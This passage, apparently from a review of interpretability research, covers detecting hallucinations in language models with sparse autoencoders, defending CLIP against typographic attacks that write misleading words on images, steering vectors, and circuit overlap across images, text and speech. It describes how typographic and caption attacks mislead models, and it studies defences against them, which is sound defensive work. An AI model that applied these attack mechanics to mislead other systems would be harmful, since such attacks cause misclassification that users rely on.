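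$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} f_j(\bar{z}_j)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the response contains unsupported text, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Because the terms are added, a user can see how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

When the researchers tested RAGLens on responses written by the same model that it was reading, its AUC on RAGTruth was 0.841 for Llama-2-7B and 0.896 for the 13B version, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP. These figures combine the three tasks. In a second experiment, which used responses from various models, the researchers also trained and tested on each task separately:

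| Trained on | 7B, summaries | 7B, questions | 13B, summaries | 13B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.833 |
| Question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.662 | 0.877 |
| Descriptions from data | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.737 |

Errors were harder to detect in summaries than in answers to questions. Even a detector trained on summaries did better on answers, especially with the 13B model. The combined 13B result was 0.867, compared with 0.754 for summaries alone. If some tasks produce errors more often than others, a detector tested on all of them can also score higher simply by recognising the task.

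Two other datasets consist entirely of summaries. RAGLens reached about 0.83 on AggreFact, which contains news summaries by older models such as BART, and about 0.79 on TofuEval, which contains meeting summaries. By contrast, when Xiong and colleagues asked the Llama-2 models directly whether summaries were consistent with their sources, the models' answers were little better than chance. The models' activations therefore contain information about errors that their answers don't reflect.

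Llama did not write the AggreFact summaries, so its activations can't contain the cause of BART's mistakes. They can only indicate, as Llama reads a summary, that it doesn't match its source. The features that detect these mismatches might also contribute to Llama's own errors, but accurate detection doesn't establish that.

Sparsity may not be essential either. In tests on a smaller Llama model, RAGLens worked better with the SAE's raw scores than with the final feature strengths, most of which the SAE had set to zero. On TofuEval, balanced accuracy, which gives faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, was 68.7% with the raw scores and 56.4% with the final strengths. The ordinary residual stream performed about as well as the SAE when the detector could use many dimensions. The SAE did better when the detector could use only a few, which also makes the detector's verdicts easier to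 inspect.

### An unsupported year

Some of the features have understandable descriptions. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B activates before unsupported numbers and times, as in "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from 24 examples per feature. When GPT-5 used this feature's description to predict activations in 24 new examples, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. However, GPT-5 had been told that the feature was related to hallucination, which may have influenced the wording. A feature that activates before any number could receive a similar description if many of the numbers in the examples were wrong.

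Xiong and colleagues tested a related feature by editing the source while leaving the summary unchanged. An article said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving a year, and the summary said "January 1, 2021". The feature was highly active on the date. It stayed active when the researchers changed the article to say 2023, but became much less active when the article said 2021.

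The summary's wording stayed the same, so the feature must respond to the relation between the summary and its source. This is better evidence than a correlation with labels, although it concerns one feature and one summary. The feature also responded to both kinds of error, since the year was an unsupported addition to the original article and contradicted the article after the change to 2023.

The researchers also changed features while a model was writing. In one example, the source gave no age and the text so far ended with "at the age of". They set the feature for unsupported numbers to three values:

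| Value of the feature | Continuation about age | Continuation about a release date |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 2016 |
| 0 | 25 | in the future |
| 20 | an unspecified age | an unspecified time frame |

If this feature caused invented numbers, removing it should have prevented them and strengthening it should have produced more. In the example about age, the opposite happened. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feature reflects that the model has detected a possible error, and that strengthening it makes the model more cautious. The feature therefore works more like a warning than a stored fact that overrides the document.

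These are individual examples, and the researchers did not report how often the change works or compare it with setting unrelated features to 20. The intervention also came after the model had written "at the age of", when the best it could produce was the awkward phrase "an unspecified age". Preventing the addition would require changing an earlier step. Some other features activated only during or after the false words, too late to have caused them.

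### Short answers are easier to trace

A method for finding features that promote errors has to specify what the model should have written instead. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, could do this because they studied short factual answers by Gemma-2-9B, with an average length of 4.9 tokens in their main dataset. They scored each SAE feature by

$$C_i = s_i\, w_i^{\top}\left(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

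where $s_i$ is the feature's strength and $w_i$ is its direction. The vectors $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are those that the model uses to score the wrong and the correct token. A positive $C_i$ means that the feature directly favours the wrong answer. One of the features that Chen and colleagues identified was most active when the model wrongly answered "1993", and another when it confused people such as Tesla and Edison.

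A detector using the 100 highest-scoring features reached an AUC of 0.93 on their main dataset and 0.80 on TriviaQA, a different set of questions. The scores describe a direct effect on the output, which is closer to a mechanism than a correlation is. But Chen and colleagues call the features causal without changing any of them to see whether the answer improves. The paper also reports accuracies of both 82.8% and 85.6% for what appears to be the same test.

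They describe errors as a sudden transition in layers 23 to 35, where the features of wrong answers move away from the average for correct ones. They measure this with a squared distance and don't adjust for the size of the activations. If the activations grow with depth, the distance can grow too, even if right and wrong answers are no easier to tell apart.

All of this evidence comes from question answering. In summaries, the method would be hardest to apply to additions. For the version of the medal article that states the year as 2023, a researcher could fix the summary up to "January 1," and compare the scores for "2021" and "2023". Activation patching could then show which heads carry the year from the article and which MLPs favour a different one. But for the original article, no year is correct. The model should have ended the phrase or worded the sentence differently, so the researcher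 would have no single token to compare with "2021".

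## Does knowing the mechanism help to correct a model?

If an explanation of a model's error is right, changing the part of the model it identifies should correct the error. Xiong and colleagues' feature for unsupported numbers failed this test, because the model still produced an unsupported age when they suppressed the feature. A successful correction supports the explanation only if other changes of similar size work less well. Most of the evidence comes from image models, where wrong labels are easy to count.

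### When a written word overrides the object

CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it, which is called a typographic attack. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so writing in a picture can strongly affect its output. In a made-up example, the dog adds 5 points to the score for "dog" and the letters add 7 to the score for "tiger", so CLIP outputs "tiger". Removing the letters' contribution would correct the answer, because the dog's 5 points are still there.

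To find that contribution, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained probes on the class token in every layer of OpenCLIP models of several sizes. Information about the object increased gradually with depth. Information about the written word was scarce in early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. It tended to rise after attention blocks and fall after MLPs, so the researchers looked for attention heads that bring it to the class token. They scored each head $i$ in layer $\ell$ by

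$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ in image $x$. The images were 10,000 photographs with text added to the bottom two rows of patches. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the text, 0.1 to the other patches and 0.6 to the class token itself, that image adds 0.75 to its score.

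A head that favours the bottom of every picture would also score highly. The top-scoring head in ViT-B passed a further check, because it attended more to the patches when text appeared at random places in the image. Some ordinary photographs produced the same response, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads in order of score, zeroing each head's output to the class token. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row failed to help. This removed 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and at most about 10% of the heads in any model.

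| Accuracy on attacked images (%) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 46.9 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Heads removed | 66.8 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Text blurred in the image | 68.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |

Removing the heads lowered accuracy on ordinary images from the same 100 classes by at most 0.7 points. But the last row of the table shows that a correction can do better without any knowledge of the mechanism. In that method, a text detector finds the writing and a filter blurs it before the image is passed to CLIP. The detector has to run on every image, whereas the heads only have to be removed once.

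Blurring is the right baseline for judging whether the method is useful, but testing whether the explanation is correct requires a comparison with other heads, which Hufe and colleagues do not report. Their search keeps any removal that helps on attacked images, so it might find some helpful heads even if it tried them in random order. Gandelsman and colleagues had already found that removing random heads could raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by ten points. Running the same search on randomly ordered heads would show how much the attention score contributes.

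Two other results support the explanation more directly. When the researchers made the selected heads attend more to the class token and less to the patches, attacks became less effective, and the opposite change made them more effective. Removing the heads also made CLIP worse at reading. On a test in which the model picks the word shown in an image from a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects did not fall, so the heads seem to matter much more for text than for objects.

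Hufe and colleagues also compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to place before each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. They tested both on ViT-L with three sets of photographs showing objects with misleading handwritten notes. Removing heads gave higher accuracy on two sets (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%) but much lower accuracy on the third (60.6% against 82.8%).

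The defence also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it back to 81.4%. However, the patch tokens still contain information about the text. Systems such as LLaVA pass patch tokens to a language model, so protecting the class token may not protect these systems.

### Steering along a circuit

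Żukowska and colleagues corrected the same error by changing the signals along a circuit. They ran Vi-CD with the attacked photograph as the clean input and the original photograph as the corrupted one, so the search kept the connections that carry the word's effect. For each component in the circuit and each patch position $p$, they estimated a direction $v_p$. This is the average difference between the component's outputs with and without text, after scaling each output to length 1. They then removed part of the output $h_p$ that points in this direction:

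$$c_p = \frac{\langle h_p, v_p\rangle}{\|v_p\|^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad h_p^{\text{steered}} = h_p - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_p$$

The coefficient $c_p$ measures how much of $v_p$ the output contains, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, if $v_p$ is (0, 2) and the output $h_p$ is (3, 4), then $c_p$ is 2. The corrected output is (3, 0) with $\alpha = 1$ and (3, 2) with $\alpha = 0.5$. An output of (3, −4) stays the same because ReLU replaces its negative coefficient with zero.

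The researchers tested circuits for three ways of placing the text. Attack success is the share of images that the model assigns to the written word's class.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, before → after steering | One large word | Many small words | Text in a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Accuracy on attacked images (%) | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
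| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Attack success after steering is low partly by design, because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength where it had fallen by 90%. When the attack was one large word, steering recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 points of accuracy that the attack had removed, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. For text in a border, accuracy on clean images fell by 7.2 points.

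However, all three columns above may describe images attacked with one large word. Each column starts at about 39%. In a separate list in the same paper, attack success without steering for the 12 words with detailed steering results averages 39% with one large word, 61% with many small words and 67% with text in a border. If all the circuits were tested on images with one large word, the last column shows how well a circuit found with border text works on a different attack.

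Unlike the study of attention heads, this one includes controls for location, which show that the choice of edges matters. Steering random sets of the same number of edges reduced attack success less, and less consistently. Steering only edges outside the circuit did not reduce attack success until the model's accuracy was falling sharply. Strongly steering such edges up to the middle layers made attacks more successful.

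Vi-CD steering substantially reduced attack success even when applied only to the connections into early layers, although Hufe and colleagues found little information about the word in the class token in early layers. Both results can hold if the patch tokens represent the letters first and later heads copy that information to the class token. Vi-CD steering could then block this information at the patches, before it reaches the heads that Hufe and colleagues removed.

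### Weapons in the caption

Żukowska and colleagues also tried to correct an error caused by altered captions. The RoCOCO benchmark inserts words for dangerous things, such as weapons, into image captions. A model matching a harmless photograph to its caption may then pick an altered one, as OpenCLIP did in 11.68% of cases. The researchers suppressed the directions of the circuits for three weapon classes in the image encoder, leaving the captions and text encoder unchanged.

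| Circuit | Altered captions chosen, circuit steered (%) | Altered captions chosen, random edges steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15 | 9.09 |
| Revolver | 5.69 | 9.23 |
| Rifle | 4.86 | 8.79 |

Steering the circuits lowered the rate to about 5%. The model also ranked the correct caption first slightly more often, in 42.0% to 43.5% of cases instead of 40.4%. But steering random edges produced about 40% of the reduction in the rate, so only the rest is evidence that the weapon circuits are special.

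Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the image vectors contain traces of dangerous concepts, which make the altered captions look like better matches. If a trace of "rifle" in the final image vector causes the error, subtracting the part that points towards CLIP's text vector for "rifle" might work as well as a correction based on the circuit, without tracing any connections. Comparing the two corrections would test how much knowing the circuit helps.

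### Graffiti on freight cars

Typographic attacks add a misleading cue, but models also learn misleading cues from their training images. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested whether its feature circuits could reveal and correct such errors in seven classes that earlier research had identified.

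For each class, the researchers traced a circuit for one image that contained the misleading cue. In the freight car circuit, three features in layer 9 fed the final "freight car" feature. One responded to graffiti, one to containers and one to wheels. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and one misleading feature for each of the other classes, then measured how well the model's scores separated images of the real class from images with only the cue.

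| | ImageNet accuracy | Separation score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature produced about 80% as much improvement as SpuFix, a method that inspects all the training images of each class. The features came from single photographs, so the result suggests that they matter for other images of the same class.

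Overall accuracy is a weak check on the correction's side effects. Seven classes make up 0.7% of ImageNet's 1,000, so a loss of 14 percentage points in each would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Accuracy on those classes would show whether the model still recognises real freight cars, especially ones covered in graffiti.

The main comparison also doesn't include removing any other feature. Removing the container or wheel feature instead would show whether the choice of graffiti mattered. A researcher could test whether the circuit mattered by choosing the feature that responds most to graffiti in a collection of photographs, without tracing its connection to the class. If removing that feature worked equally well, the sparse autoencoder would be enough without the circuit.

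### How many features can control CLIP?

Removing a feature works only if the feature affects the output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how often this is true. They set one SAE feature to a high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is

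$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after the change. If the probabilities start out spread thinly over the vocabulary, a feature that moves all of the probability to one word scores close to 1. One that divides it equally among ten words scores about 0.1, which was the threshold for calling a feature steerable.

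In the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) were steerable. Across the deeper layers, the share was 10% to 15%. About 100 features moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Other features had little effect or spread their effect over hundreds of words, possibly because the vocabulary had no suitable word for them.

Similar proportions of features and neurons were steerable, but there were many more features, so they gave control of more words. Testing a quarter of the features (about 12,300) gave control of about 550 words, while testing a quarter of the neurons (192) gave control of about 50. The feature sample therefore had 64 times as many directions but gave control of 11 times as many words.

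A high score doesn't show that a feature has one clear meaning, since the metric ignores whether the promoted words are related. It also doesn't show what the feature does in normal use. Joseph and colleagues raised activations to 150, which they chose because the output had stopped changing by that level. They acknowledge that such large changes may take the model outside its usual range.

Suppressing a feature sets its activation to zero, a value it often has anyway, so the model stays closer to normal operation. The researchers suppressed features that were more active when a misleading cue was present. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to classify people as male or female regardless of whether they had blond hair. Suppressing features for blond hair raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. Suppressing neurons selected in the same way in those layers did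 not raise it, and neither did suppressing random features.

This gain is small and uncertain. The reported percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, so a gain of 3.3 points would be only six photographs. It is also the best result from many combinations of layer and SAE. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, the best result rose to 86.7%.

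On Waterbirds, removing background features raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% under the looser rule. *Inside the Visual Mind* reports a much larger improvement of 48.2% on the same dataset from editing concepts in a ViT. If the starting accuracies also differ, the two gains are weak evidence of which method finds better features.

Joseph and colleagues also suppressed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, to defend against typographic attacks. Accuracy on three sets of attacked photographs rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix did slightly better on two of the sets and slightly worse on the other. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on the third set to 88%, so they don't just correct the same mistakes.

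Removing random features is a weaker control than it appears, because most of the removed features were probably inactive already, as in Ding and colleagues' noise experiment. In most layers, removing them did not change accuracy at all.

Steering can also improve accuracy without targeting a particular cue. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trained a separate SAE for each dataset and used it to alter the class token in the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, though by less than in the smaller ViT-B/16. The method includes a variant that only replaces the token with its reconstruction. This is the right baseline because Joseph and colleagues found in their work on Prisma that reconstruction alone sometimes improves CLIP's performance, so a gain from steering may not come from strengthening the right concepts.

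### Steering a summary

A steering vector for a language model is usually the difference between its average activations on two sets of text, such as cheerful and neutral ones. The user adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream as the model writes:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) evaluates steering vectors on free-form summarisation because it is a harder test than multiple choice, where steering only has to move probability from one given answer to another. When a model writes a summary, steering applies at every token, including those that name people or report numbers. A vector that makes a summary more cheerful might also make it repetitive, or lead the model to claim that nobody died in a fire that killed three people.

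Tests of steering have to measure control and quality together. Suppose a summariser devotes 30% of its sentences to the topic a user wants, and 5% of its sentences are unsupported. Strong steering might raise these figures to 70% and 20%, and weaker steering might raise them to 50% and 8%. If asking for the topic in the prompt also raises its share to 50% but leaves unsupported sentences at 5%, prompting is the better method at that level of control, even though strong steering can increase the topic's share further.

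Prompting is the baseline for judging whether steering is useful, as blurring was for typographic attacks. A second baseline is to raise the output scores of words related to the topic, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. To test whether the direction matters, a researcher can compare it with random vectors of the same length added in the same layer. To test whether the layer matters, the researcher has to steer other layers too, just as Mishra's targeted LoRA needed a comparison with other sets of three layers.

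A vector that passes these tests may still not be part of how the model normally selects a topic or tone. Cao and Wang's attention masks also improved content selection, but a separate model determined which words to hide. Steering may similarly add a preference that the summariser would not have developed on its own.

### What a successful repair proves

Researchers have reduced typographic errors in CLIP by removing attention heads, steering connections and suppressing SAE features. Jiang and colleagues reduced them by moving high-norm outliers onto the patches that contain the written word. These sites can't each be the only source of the error. The word's influence has to travel from the patches to the class token, and interrupting it anywhere on that path can restore the correct label.

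A successful repair therefore shows that changing the chosen site can correct the error. If comparable changes elsewhere fail, it also shows that the effect is specific to that site. The explanation of what the site does could still be wrong. Suppose the heads Hufe and colleagues removed respond to any dense pattern of sharp strokes, and letters are just the most common example. Removing the heads would stop the attacks just as well, but it would be wrong to call them text-reading heads.

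Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the model meaningless marks with the same density and contrast as letters. If the heads attend to these marks as strongly as to words, the heads are not specific to text. The fall in word recognition doesn't favour either explanation, because both predict it.

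## Which methods and findings carry over between images and text?

Much of the evidence about ViTs comes from methods that researchers first developed on language models. A method can be useful in a new setting even if none of the earlier findings hold there, so a claim of transfer has to specify which methods or findings carry over.

A method such as activation patching can run on a new model without error and still produce misleading results. To show that the method carries over, researchers have to repeat its controls in the new setting, for example by checking that the circuits it finds preserve more of the model's behaviour than random circuits of the same size. Edge attribution patching (EAP) runs on ViTs, but it did little better there than removing edges at random.

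To show that two models contain the same kind of component, such as a curve detector or a copying head, researchers have to define the component by what it does and test that definition in both models. They can't match components by position, because separately trained models share no weights, so head 5 in layer 7 of one has no special relation to head 5 in layer 7 of the other. Similar attention maps are some evidence, but intervening on the component should also have similar effects in both models.

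The strongest claim is that a specific circuit carries over, meaning that the same heads and neurons perform the same task on both images and text. This claim makes sense only within one model or between models with a common origin, such as Llama-7B and the fine-tuned versions that kept its entity-tracking circuit. If it holds, the image and text circuits should overlap more than expected by chance, and one should be able to replace the other.

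### Adapting methods to images

Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* argues that many language-model techniques transfer cleanly to ViTs because the architectures are so similar. Most of the difficulties come from the input and the task.

Circuit studies of language models usually use short prompts, whereas a ViT processes hundreds of patches. With $T$ tokens and $f$ features, measuring token by token how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next takes about $T \times f$ backward passes per layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages over tokens and needs only about $f$ passes. With 197 tokens, this explains its roughly 200-fold speedup, but averaging loses spatial detail.

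Larger patches also reduce the number of tokens. With 32-pixel patches, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 49 patch tokens and a class token, so an attention map has 2,500 entries, compared with 38,809 for 16-pixel patches. Joseph's project includes a small three-layer ViT of this kind, whose attention maps a person can inspect. However, smaller patches make ViTs more accurate, so a model that is easy to inspect may be less capable.

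In a decoder-only language model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, but in a vision Transformer the patch tokens can all attend to one another. It can therefore be unclear which way information is flowing, and Joseph notes that some language-model techniques break as a result. Tokens in the encoder of a summariser such as BART can also all attend to one another. Intervening on one token at a time can help to separate the directions, but researchers have no standard shortcut.

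Patching also needs a second input that differs in one known respect. In text this can be done by swapping a single word, but photographs have no equivalent. In the talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the shortage of causal work on multimodal models to the lack of good methods for corrupting images, and presents one called NOTICE. For ViTs, Żukowska and colleagues used photographs with the main object removed. A simpler option is to use a second image with a different answer, but a picture with three bananas may differ from a picture with two in layout as well as number, and patching then measures the effect of both.

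Tasks are also harder to define for images than for text. Prompts in language research often follow a template, so the model has to do the same thing each time. Photographs of zebras share only their label, and the model might recognise one zebra by its stripes and another by the shape of its head. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which could represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

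Żukowska and colleagues search for one circuit per class, so their circuit for a class such as "zebra" may combine several ways of recognising the animal. The feature circuits avoid this mixing by explaining one image at a time, but this makes it harder to draw general conclusions. In vision-language models, a question can define the task more precisely, so the same picture can be used to test counting or colour recognition.

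Noisy gradients affect any method that uses them to estimate importance. In the supervised ViT of the residual replacement study, neuron circuits chosen with ordinary gradients reached a circuit faithfulness of 23.0%, slightly below the 24.9% for random neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect on the rest of the circuit raised this only to 26.3%, but also correcting the gradients raised it to 61.4%. In CLIP, the correction greatly improved feature circuits but raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits only from 30.2% to 32.4%. Noisy gradients therefore only partly explain why neurons make poor circuits. Żukowska and colleagues patch every edge instead, which requires no gradients.

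### Adapting methods to summaries

Circuit research commonly uses only prompts that have one-word answers and fit a template in which each position always holds the same type of token. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) selected their prompts this way in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, and describe both constraints as standard. News summarisation meets neither constraint, and researchers have no established replacement for them.

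Long inputs make a template impractical. In short prompts about famous people, the first four tokens might always contain the name. In news articles, a factory owner's name might be the 12th token in one story and the 340th in another, so averaging a head's importance at token 12 over many articles would combine unrelated content. Averaging over all tokens, as researchers do for ViTs, would remove the difference between a fact in the opening sentence and the same fact near the end, which is part of what a study of content selection should explain.

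The number of possible routes also grows. In a decoder-only model, an article of 781 tokens allows 305,371 pairs in which one token can attend to another or to itself. Grouping tokens by sentence would reduce this number and keep some information about position. Xu and Durrett already used sentences as units when they added and removed parts of the input, so a circuit method could do the same with each sentence's activations.

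The effect of an intervention on a summarisation model is hard to measure because a text has many valid summaries. For example, a model might begin a summary with "Three people died" with probability 0.4 and "A fire killed three" with probability 0.1, and patching a head might swap the two probabilities. A test that scores only "Three people died" would show a large effect, but the total probability of reporting the deaths would still be 0.5, because the head affects the wording and not the choice of fact. Adding up the probabilities of several sentences that state the same fact would partly solve this, although no list will contain every wording.

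A summary also has no single token that contains the answer. Work on image captions, which are free-form text too, offers one possible adaptation. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects descriptive words, mainly nouns and adjectives, from captions for photographs. It then traces each chosen word back through the features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder:

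$$S = \sum_{l,i} f_i^{(l)}\left(d_i^{(l)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y\right)$$

Here $f_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $l$, $d_i^{(l)}$ is the feature's direction, and $\nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y$ is how much the chosen word's score $y$ changes with small changes in that layer. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the score for "dog" by 1.5, the feature contributes 3. The researchers use these scores to find the image patches that matter most, then remove those patches and measure how the output changes.

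The same approach could explain a name or number in a summary, but only given the words before it. For example, it could show why a model wrote "three" after "The fire killed", but not why the model reported the deaths at all. To study how the model selects what to report, researchers would need to measure earlier tokens, especially at the start of the summary, where Xu and Durrett found signs of selection.

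### The same task in pictures and words

Nikankin and colleagues directly compared circuits for pictures and text. They gave three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. In the counting task, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana", and was then asked how many bananas there were. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the sentiment of a scene.

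Text prompts don't pass through these models' image encoders, so the comparison covers only the language decoder, which processes both images and text. It can show whether the decoder uses the same components for both, but it doesn't compare CLIP or DINOv2 with a language model.

The researchers scored attention heads and individual MLP neurons with the same averaged gradients that EAP-IG uses for edges. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-scoring components whose circuit faithfulness was above 80%. They then divided each circuit by position into the data (the picture or list), the query (the question) and the final token, where the model generates its answer.

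They compared circuits by their intersection over union (IoU), the shared components as a fraction of those in either circuit, and corrected it for chance:

$$\text{NIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 components and each circuit contains 100 of them. If two circuits share 40 components, their IoU is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random circuits of this size would share about 10, giving an IoU of 10/190, or about 0.05. Correcting for this chance overlap lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.21.

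The image and text circuits overlapped by only 18% on average, with almost no overlap for the data, 12% for the query and 38% for the final token. The low overlap for the query is surprising because the question is almost identical in both versions.

Differences in circuit size lower these scores somewhat. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and the image circuits 15%. Even if a circuit of 7 components lay entirely inside one of 15, the IoU would be only 7/15, or 0.47. The size difference therefore makes 100% an unrealistic reference point for the total, but it can't explain an overlap close to zero.

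Circuits for images and text may work similarly even if they share few components. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping corresponding parts of the two circuits. Swapping the query or answer components had little effect on circuit faithfulness, whereas swapping the data components reduced it to the level obtained with random components. The models therefore process images and words differently at first, but later use partly different components to do similar work.

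A second experiment tested whether the early difference matters. The vectors for picture tokens become more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, but by then the model has already moved much of their information to the question tokens. The researchers therefore copied the later vectors back into earlier layers, which is called back-patching. Accuracy on picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing 32% of the gap with text. Back-patching text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports the idea that the early difference matters, although the text tasks had less room for improvement.

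### How much should two circuits overlap?

An overlap of 18% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for text would overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks, across six tasks and five language models. The circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Removing another task's circuit damaged performance almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Much of the overlap therefore came from components that the model needs for many tasks. A similar overlap between picture and text circuits would not show that the model has a shared mechanism for counting.

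Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. Nikankin and colleagues also used individual neurons, so instability may account for some of the difference they found between images and text, although averaging their scores over many prompts should make the circuits more stable. Comparing two circuits for the same text task, each from a separate sample of prompts, would show how much instability remains.

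The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal for dividing credit among components. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, which was less than the overlap between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A study that used one method for images and another for text could therefore find a large difference between the image and text circuits even if the model used the same components for both.

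Small changes to a text task can also prevent a circuit from transferring. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or domain. Average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. On an entity-binding task, one variant's circuit reached only 39% faithfulness on another variant, whose own circuit reached 93%, even though the two circuits had an overlap of 0.46. These figures are for edges, so they aren't directly comparable with the image results, but they show that moderate overlap is weak evidence that one circuit can replace another.

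The exchange experiments by Nikankin and colleagues are more informative than their overlap scores, but the control used random components, and components from an unrelated text task might also keep the model working. If the query components for arithmetic worked as well in the counting task as those for counting pictures, the exchange would show only that both sets contain general-purpose components for reading questions.

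Overlap in neuron activity is even weaker evidence of shared mechanisms, because a neuron can be active without contributing to the answer. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that vision-language models and text-only mathematical models activate many of the same neurons. This is consistent with shared mechanisms, but some of the models compared have the same language backbone, so their neurons have a common origin and are likely to remain similar.

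### Replacing pictures with speech

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to speech, using Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox, two models that accept both recordings and text. Each task concerned a single fact in a sentence, such as whether someone had married two or three times. The researchers made the recordings with text-to-speech software.

| Overlap with the text circuit | Pictures | Speech |
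|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, over 0.40 in Ultravox |
| Query | 0.12 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Final token | 0.38 | 0.66–0.89 |
| Effect of exchanging data components | Falls to random level | Falls to near random level |
| Effect of exchanging query or answer components | Small | Small |

At positions after the data tokens, speech and text circuits overlap much more than picture and text circuits do, possibly because a recording contains the same words as the text, whereas a picture has to be described. But the models and tasks also differ, and the speech tasks all required a choice between two options, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the type of input.

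Overlap can be a poor guide to whether components are interchangeable. In Ultravox, the data components overlapped by more than 0.40, but exchanging them still reduced performance to near-random levels. In the picture study, the query components overlapped by only 0.12 but were largely interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test what components do as well as count how many are shared.

Cho and colleagues also tested the models on recordings that disagreed with the text. The models followed the recording in 18% to 44% of cases across models and tasks. Removing the text circuit raised that share to between 67% and 95%, while removing the audio circuit lowered the share in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. The information in the recording was therefore still available when the model followed the text, much as CLIP still represents an object that has a misleading word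 on it.

Back-patching also carried over to speech, where it had a similar benefit. It increased the average share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference.

### Features shared by image models

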